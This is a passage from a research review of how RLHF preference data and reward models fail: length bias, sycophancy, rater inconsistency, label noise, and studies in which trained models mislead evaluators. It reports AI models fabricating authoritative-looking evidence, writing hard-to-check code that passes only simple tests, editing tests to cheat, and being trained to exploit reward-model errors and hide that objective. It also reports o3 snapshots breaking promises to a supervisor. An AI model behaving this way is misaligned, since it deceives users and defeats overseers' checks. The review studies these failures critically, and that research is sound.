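Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three sets of comparisons in *A Long Way to Go*. Only WebGPT, a collection of long answers to questions, had labels from human annotators. For each set, they measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one. They also trained a reward model and measured how its scores correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Comparisons | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
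|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | Votes on a website | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The WebGPT annotators preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. The pattern of learning in the reward models suggests why. They never became confident about most comparisons. In those they confidently got right, the longer answer had usually won, and in those they confidently got wrong, the shorter answer had usually won.

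Training a policy with PPO against the WebGPT reward model increased its average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 53% for Stack Exchange and 27% for RLCD.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT questions, the policy trained with this formula beat the starting model 56% of the time, and the policy trained on the real reward model beat it 58% of the time. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-trained policy did (141 tokens against 118), and these won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty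 discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

Length bias is sometimes avoidable. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained new reward models on the rest. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, so the model had learned little from the annotators' choices once length no longer predicted them. On Stack Exchange, accuracy was still 61.9%. The policy trained with the Stack Exchange reward model wrote shorter answers than the ordinary PPO policy (148 tokens against 257), and the judges preferred them 57% of the time.

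### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted the human choice correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

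Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, so the data don't show a general preference for flattery over truth.

The researchers also tested the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. For 95% of 266 common misconceptions, it scored a reply that agreed with the user above a brief, truthful correction. The test was demanding because each agreeing reply was the one an earlier reward model had scored highest out of 4,096, while the corrections gave no explanation. Truthful replies that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing ones, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply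 still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so users who rate replies to their own questions may prefer the truthful explanation less often.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat their mistake, but during reinforcement learning the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that they said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be its only source.

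Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. One form of sycophancy, giving up a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models trained only to predict text but present in every version that had been trained further. That further training includes imitation of sample answers as well as preference optimisation, so this finding alone doesn't show that raters are the cause.

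Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an LLM judge to assess both how agreeable a reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a first set of 299 examples, the judge matched the majority of three human labels 92% of the time. The researchers applied the judge to HH-RLHF, to votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

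| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, the difference in favor of agreement was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. The result depends heavily on who rates the replies and on the rating task.

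Even a modest preference can matter after strong optimisation. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply in HH-RLHF won about 59% of the time, a lead of 0.35 reward points under the Bradley–Terry formula. If a reward model gave every agreeing reply that bonus, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by about 35. A reward model that distinguished valid claims from invalid ones would do less harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on the human data, so they didn't measure which happens.

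The researchers trained a small model with LLM judges, using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed particular values. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For all 20, inappropriate agreement was more common when the instructions emphasised the value than when they suppressed it, averaging 39.9% and 36.9% respectively. For 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

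Both studies used language models to identify agreement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not examining whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, but these came from the researchers and other experts, not ordinary users.

### Raters who miss a swapped choice

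*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) questions whether biased raters have real preferences at all. It uses an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for the alternative. In the original 2005 version, participants chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from the HH-RLHF dataset. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed participants the reply they had selected and asked why they had chosen it. In four of those ten cases, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the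 other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

But someone who misses a swap on a later page may still have had a good reason for their first choice. They may simply fail to recognise which of two similar texts is on the screen, especially with no second text for comparison. The reasons participants wrote support this explanation. About 35% referred to something in the reply they had originally chosen, 21% referred to the swapped reply, and 36% were too vague to classify. Among the undetected swaps with an identifiable reason, 62% of the reasons matched the original choice. Language models did most of this classification, with manual checks.

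The swap also came after the participant had chosen. Ordinary annotation has no such swap, and the first choice goes into the training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence about written explanations than about the choices themselves. About a fifth of the explanations defended a reply that the writer had just rejected. Some developers may use written explanations to check or supplement ratings.

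Showing people the same pair again later would test the first choice better, but Wu leaves this for future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Many choices may have been close to arbitrary, but it is equally possible that people's preferences differ or that the replies were about equally good.

### LLM judges told that they chose the other answer

Wu then tested fifteen language models as judges on 200 pairs of replies. For each pair, the model chose a reply and gave its reasons. The next message, calmly worded, said the model had chosen the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

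The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. In another version, the models gave their choice without reasons. This made four of them significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it. The surge from near zero to over 50% in Wu's abstract describes the most extreme case.

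Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly restated a model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two.

An LLM judge in a training pipeline usually scores replies without anyone disputing its verdict, so these failures wouldn't normally affect its labels. They would matter where judges debate each other or a person challenges their decisions. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest judges in 2026 may behave differently.

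### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In the third experiment, Wu flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data. The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred reply scored than the rejected one, on average, in unaltered test comparisons. The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were flipped, and the larger model's when about 33% were. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

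The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures respond so differently. If raters choose A over B with probability p, and a share s of all labels is flipped at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes

(1 − s) · p + s · (1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2s) · (p − 0.5).

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the reply that raters prefer still gets most of the labels. Accuracy can therefore stay high, but the preferred reply's lead shrinks. If raters prefer reply A 95% of the time, A's lead is 2.94 in log-odds. With 16% of labels flipped, 80.6% of labels favour A, and the lead falls to 1.42.

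A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. The ideal policy depends on the reward divided by β, the weight of the KL penalty, so if every reward were halved, a developer could compensate by halving β. Changes in the ranking of replies are more serious. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked the two replies differently from the original reward model on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flipped, on 20%.

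Wu also tested whether the altered reward models could still select good replies by best-of-n sampling from 64 candidates. The reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold model and scored the selected replies. These gold scores improved less as the share of flipped labels increased, and with 50% flipped they were no better than for random selection. The altered models' own scores kept rising with n, which is unavoidable because adding candidates can never lower the highest score. The result shows a loss of information from the original labels, which may themselves contain mistakes.

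A careless rater who picks at random is still right half the time, so a 16% error rate corresponds to about a third of choices being random, and a 33% error rate to about two thirds. Wu's study of swapped choices does not estimate how many real choices are random.

Wu reports that the correlation between score and length grew from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. However, the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which reflects the size of differences in scores, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped, then fell to 0.15 with 50% flipped. Noisy labels may therefore increase reliance on length, but the evidence is weaker than the change from 0.16 to 0.39 suggests.

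Flipping the labels of close comparisons harmed the reward models most. When Wu flipped the labels of the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, both models lost nearly all of their signal. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the comparisons with the largest margins instead.

Wu connects this to the judging experiment, in which models were more likely to accept a false claim about their choice when their preference was weak. But Wu reversed all the close calls, while someone who guesses gets about half of them right. The reversals therefore represent a consistent bias, such as a preference for the more confident reply, better than they represent guessing.

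### Ratings without a preference behind them

A more radical criticism is that some ratings don't express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow three categories from research on surveys and decisions. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were almost unrelated to the answers they had given months earlier.

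A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, so it depends on wording and context. For example, people choose differently depending on whether the same risk is described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

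The researchers looked for evidence in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artefacts and one as a real but unsettled preference.

One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and the researchers considered this a non-attitude. A neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 from one annotator. The researchers called this a measurement artefact, since the 47 suggests careless reading.

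The 57% is a share of cases selected for their inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on interpretation, since inattention could explain the scores for "Hello" just as well as the lack of an opinion.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, ratings sometimes changed with a prompt's wording. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale, while 70.8% were within 15 points. These percentages come from only three pairs of prompts, so they may not apply to other material.

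Annotators who were more consistent than the median also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

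They also accept that many ratings reflect real preferences, particularly when one reply is clearly better. Their data are scores on a 100-point scale, and choosing between two concrete replies may be easier. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to an insult. A person who picks A over B 75% of the time in varying contexts has a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn. But a non-attitude, a weak preference and a response to wording can all produce the same inconsistent labels, and each needs a different remedy.

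### Changes during a rating session

Some studies have measured how earlier judgments affect later ones. Hosking and colleagues found a priming effect, in which material annotators had already seen influenced their ratings. *Who Validates the Validators?* describes people revising their criteria as they graded more outputs. Outside AI, Wu cites experiments in which people chose between faces and were then shown the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Those who accepted the swap tended to choose that face again later. None of these findings shows how ratings change over hours of paid work.

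Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could produce a more systematic change. They hypothesize that annotators who work with distressing material for a long time come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They present a plan for testing this, but no measurements.

Their calculation shows how such a change could persist in a large dataset. Suppose annotators make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply. That reply's overall share of choices then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If raters would otherwise have been evenly split, the comforting reply gains a reward advantage of about 0.12. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds that the trained model gives that reply by about 3.3. Collecting more labels under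 the same conditions would not remove the 3-point shift.

Shared conditions would also make a dataset less informative than one of the same size from independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, their judgments carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The numbers in both calculations are invented. Public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is unclear how far that evidence applies to people who compare chatbot replies.

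A developer could test the hypothesis by checking whether preferences shift as sessions get longer or as annotators see more distressing prompts. The comparison would have to account for changes in topic, instructions and model versions. It would also need records of individual raters' work, which companies rarely publish.

### Where ratings do track quality

Much of the evidence also supports human ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, annotators gave the lower score to a text written for the wrong prompt more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on individual errors ranged from 0.64 for factual mistakes, which take effort to check, to 0.94 for refusals.

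Optimising for imperfect ratings can still improve truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, then used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of its replies. The selected replies were more truthful on average. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the replies selected from 4,096 candidates were still sycophantic, compared with 25% for a selector that always preferred truthful replies.

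Pooling several ratings helps when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If five independent raters each choose the better reply 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, perhaps because a false answer sounds more convincing, the majority is right 41% of the time. Real raters often share biases, which reduces the benefit of pooling even when each is usually right. Even a large and careful panel can miss the option with the highest average value when its members want different things, as the Borda-count result shows.

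Sharma and colleagues suggest collecting more judgments per comparison or giving raters assistance. Extra raters should help most with visible faults, which individual raters already judge fairly well. For questions like the one about the indemnity clause, where the reassuring reply might persuade most people without legal training, a developer would do better to pay for one lawyer's opinion than for twenty more quick ratings.

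## Training experiments checked against correct answers

When raters approve of more answers after training, either the answers have improved or the wrong ones have become more convincing. A task with known answers makes it possible to tell which. If a share c of the answers is correct, and raters approve a share a of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones, then

approval = c · a + (1 − c) · f.

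Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Raters then approve 60% of all answers. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60%, approval rises to 64%. Approval also rises to 64% if the share of correct answers stays the same but raters come to approve 48% of the wrong ones. A developer who sees only the approval figure can't tell whether the answers have become more accurate or more persuasive. The share of wrong answers that raters approve is the false positive rate, and measuring it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

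### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues measured all of these quantities on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Several readers with no time limit had established the correct answers. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

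The policies were two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate sample answers and then applied PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a general one trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed a problem's two simplest tests.

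People then judged outputs from before and after PPO on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the whole passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

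| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

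In the first row, approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points but overall approval rose by only 6. If both versions were wrong on 40% of questions, for example, the extra false approvals alone would have raised overall approval by 9.6 points, so approval of correct answers must have fallen. The evaluators apparently got worse at recognising both correct and wrong answers. They could also answer "not sure", which counted as disagreeing with the model even when the model was right, so the 58.5% error rate is not directly comparable with guessing between two options.

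Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The evidence for programming was borderline, however (p = 0.049), with only ten evaluators. Reduced effort doesn't explain the result either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after PPO and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

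The outputs suggest how the models became more convincing. The models invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after PPO, but the earlier evidence was sometimes irrelevant or supported the other option, while the later evidence was consistent and looked authoritative. In one programming example, the program written after PPO passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's own. The program written before PPO passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let the evaluator find the mistake easily. Incorrect programs written after PPO had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on simple tests of the kind the reward had used.

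Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically by training a classifier on the model's internal activations. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

In a control run, the researchers rewarded correctness directly, and people judged 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and many evaluators chose "not sure", presumably because the reward did not depend on the argument.

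### Shortened passages and a reward model that never saw them

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the experiment's code, intending to build on it. They first reproduced the reading result with the general reward model, as the reward rose during PPO while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

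They traced this to the input passages, which average about 5,000 tokens and which the code cut to fit a limit of 482. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to determine the answer. For most questions, the policy could therefore only guess and make its guess sound good.

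The reward models couldn't check the guess either, because they received the question, the two options and the model's argument but not the passage. The task-specific one had also been trained without passages. Without the passage, a reward model can learn what a convincing argument looks like but has little basis for learning which arguments are true. Chandna and colleagues regard both problems as major bugs that would make misleading behaviour more likely, and they object that the paper never mentions them. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could not have worked out the real set-up from the table.

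On the programming task, the code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected about 30% of them by one count in the re-examination and 35% by another. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, too few for some of the benchmark's sample solutions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

They then corrected the reading experiment for the general reward model. Both models received the full passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process such long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, instead of answering first, and rewrote the prompts to describe a system for marking quotations that match the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to 50%. Their appendix gives the rise as 36%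 to 70%. By either figure, true performance rose along with the reward.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to giving the policy short passages and the reward model none. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement in the repaired run. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so reward hacking, as they defined it, had stopped even though the information was still missing. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The change of model or prompts must have played a part, and they did not test those two separately.

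Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than the original claim. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while correctness hardly changed, and a run with rising reward and flat accuracy would fit that finding. Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so it is unknown whether people would have found the later arguments in this run more convincing. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task. Each run with full passages took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time.

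The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the passage imitates people who have too little time to check a long text, and that judges in earlier research on AI debate hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The original authors also said that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford training on long texts. They pointed out that they had never prompted the models to deceive or rewarded deception of people, and described the work as a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. Their paper had presented the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline.

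The reply is more persuasive about raters than about the policy. A hurried rater does resemble a reward model with limited information, though the study's evaluators had the passage and could at least search it. But developers who want correct answers would normally give the policy the text it is asked about.

### What survives of the original result

Nothing in the re-examination contradicts the finding that people approved more wrong answers after PPO than before, even though they had the full passage and money at stake. The policy learned a persuasive style from a reward model that couldn't see the passage, and that style also persuaded people who could. This is an experimental counterpart to the partial-observation model, in which training favours whatever looks best to a rater who can't see everything.

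The claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect is now much weaker. On the reading task, the increases of about 24 points in the false positive rate come from a setup in which the policy usually lacked the text needed to answer the question and the reward model lacked the passage needed to check the answer. They are poor estimates for a system in which both have the relevant text. If the control run used the same shortened passages, however, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right when the reward depended on correctness, so the reward model's missing passage may have mattered more than the policy's missing text.

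The programming result is less affected, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward was based on real tests. Passing two simple tests is still much easier than passing 34, and the evaluators' own tests tended to be simple too. But nobody has repeated the experiment with longer time limits, and ten evaluators is a small sample.

Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in production systems trained on users' feedback. But they question how often the incentive has an effect when the feedback comes from paid annotators, which the original experiment can't settle.

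### A legal model that ran out of room

Token limits also complicate a more recent experiment. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The experiment used no human ratings. The reward was a formula that counted case citations, legal jargon and words, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and ignored whether the answer was right.

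Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model had been told to end each response with a line stating "Yes" or "No", and the share of responses with such a line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still had one, 65.7% were correct, which accounts for all of the 7.2% accuracy (0.109 × 0.657). The rest counted as failures because they contained no answer.

Sahoo and Shenk describe this as a model that avoids committing itself, but they acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the answer line may have been cut off. The software stopped every response at 256 tokens, while the reward kept increasing with length well beyond that. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Running the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right, but they left this for later.

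It is also unclear whether the model's legal reasoning got worse. The 65.7% is higher than the 55.6% before training, but in a smaller test the figure fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five. The experiment used one model and one random seed. It shows that rewarding a model for looking like a lawyer can ruin its usefulness, which is unsurprising when nothing in the reward depends on answering. The result has little bearing on human raters, who would probably notice a missing answer.

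### Ratings given after the consequences

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the prediction, so an assistant can earn a good rating for bad advice by making the user optimistic. A developer could wait and ask for the rating after the results are known. *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation* (Liang et al., 2025) tested a faster version, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome, such as what happens after a customer buys the recommended product, before giving a rating.

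Liang and colleagues compared training on ratings made after seeing simulated outcomes with ordinary RLHF, using both PPO and DPO, on assistants that advised people about purchases, restaurants and online courses. Training on the later ratings produced assistants that served users' real interests better, and human evaluations supported this. Liang and colleagues also argue that simulated outcomes can help even when they come from the AI's own model of the world, because the rating no longer depends on the expectations the advice created.

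These conditions suit the method, because a shopper soon finds out whether a product has the feature the assistant promised, and few outcomes matter. The designer with the indemnity clause is a harder case. Suppose 5% of the people who follow the reassuring reply face a ruinous claim, and the other 95% are glad to have had a simple answer. Raters asked years later would still prefer that reply 95% of the time. Hindsight corrects their expectations, but counting their preferences leaves out how much the 5% lost. If the outcomes are simulated, raters will also learn about lawsuits only if the simulation includes them.

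### Whether models come to aim at the rating

The models described so far could have learned particular habits that earn high scores, such as quoting confidently or writing programs that pass simple tests. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards correct answers, checking against known answers doesn't distinguish such a model from one that tries to be correct. The two behave differently only when the model's information about the grader changes.

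In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe a language model they trained at Anthropic to exploit errors in a reward model. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They first trained the model on synthetic news articles, research abstracts and company memos that described these errors as real. At this stage the model knew about the errors but exploited them no more than an ordinary model did. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, using sample responses and then reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those errors.

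The model also began to exploit the other five, although the researchers had removed examples where those could apply from the sample responses and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting them. It also responded to new errors described in a prompt. In one test, it received several news articles, including one that reported that reward models overrate code blocks. When asked about an unrelated article on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this behavior.

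*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The resulting model also exploited the five held-out errors. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well, so the type of training seems to matter.

The setup was almost entirely artificial. The researchers invented the errors, told the model about them, rewarded it for exploiting most of them and trained it to conceal what it was doing. They included the concealment because the study's main purpose was to test whether auditors could discover the hidden objective. Three of four teams did, and all three had access to the training data. The experiments show that a model can generalise from exploiting known errors to exploiting any error it hears of,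 but not that ordinary training produces such a model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in a real training run. Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

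The conflict between the two parties is essential. In early tests, Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. If p is how often a copy shows some feature when the grader favours it, and q is how often the other copy shows it when the grader opposes it, the measure is

gap = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)).

A positive gap means the model's output agrees with the grader's judgment. The logarithms make changes comparable whether a feature starts out common or rare.

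They tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, the exception being the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did. The method also identified two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

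The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots on average sided with the grader more strongly against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The snapshots differed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

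Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so documents saying that the grader rewarded completion changed little. The large effect came from documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. The model then became honest, even though the same documents said that the leadership preferred a completed task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

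This set-up is less artificial than Anthropic's, because nobody trained the o3 snapshots to pursue the grader's approval. The experiment still relied on implanted false beliefs, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Both versions of the documents made the early snapshot much more honest, probably by drawing attention to promises. The upward trend also comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots were not the released model.

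The grader in these documents was an automatic code checker, and neither experiment trained a model on human ratings. Pursuing a grader's approval should also earn a model more reward under human ratings, but people's preferences may be harder to predict than the results of a test suite, which would make the strategy harder to learn. Applying the same measurement to successive snapshots from an RLHF run would test this directly.

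## Simulated users compared with real ones

When developers train an assistant on whole conversations, a language model often plays the user. This simulated user can write the user's messages and rate the assistant. Errors in the messages affect the trained assistant through different mechanisms than errors in the ratings do.

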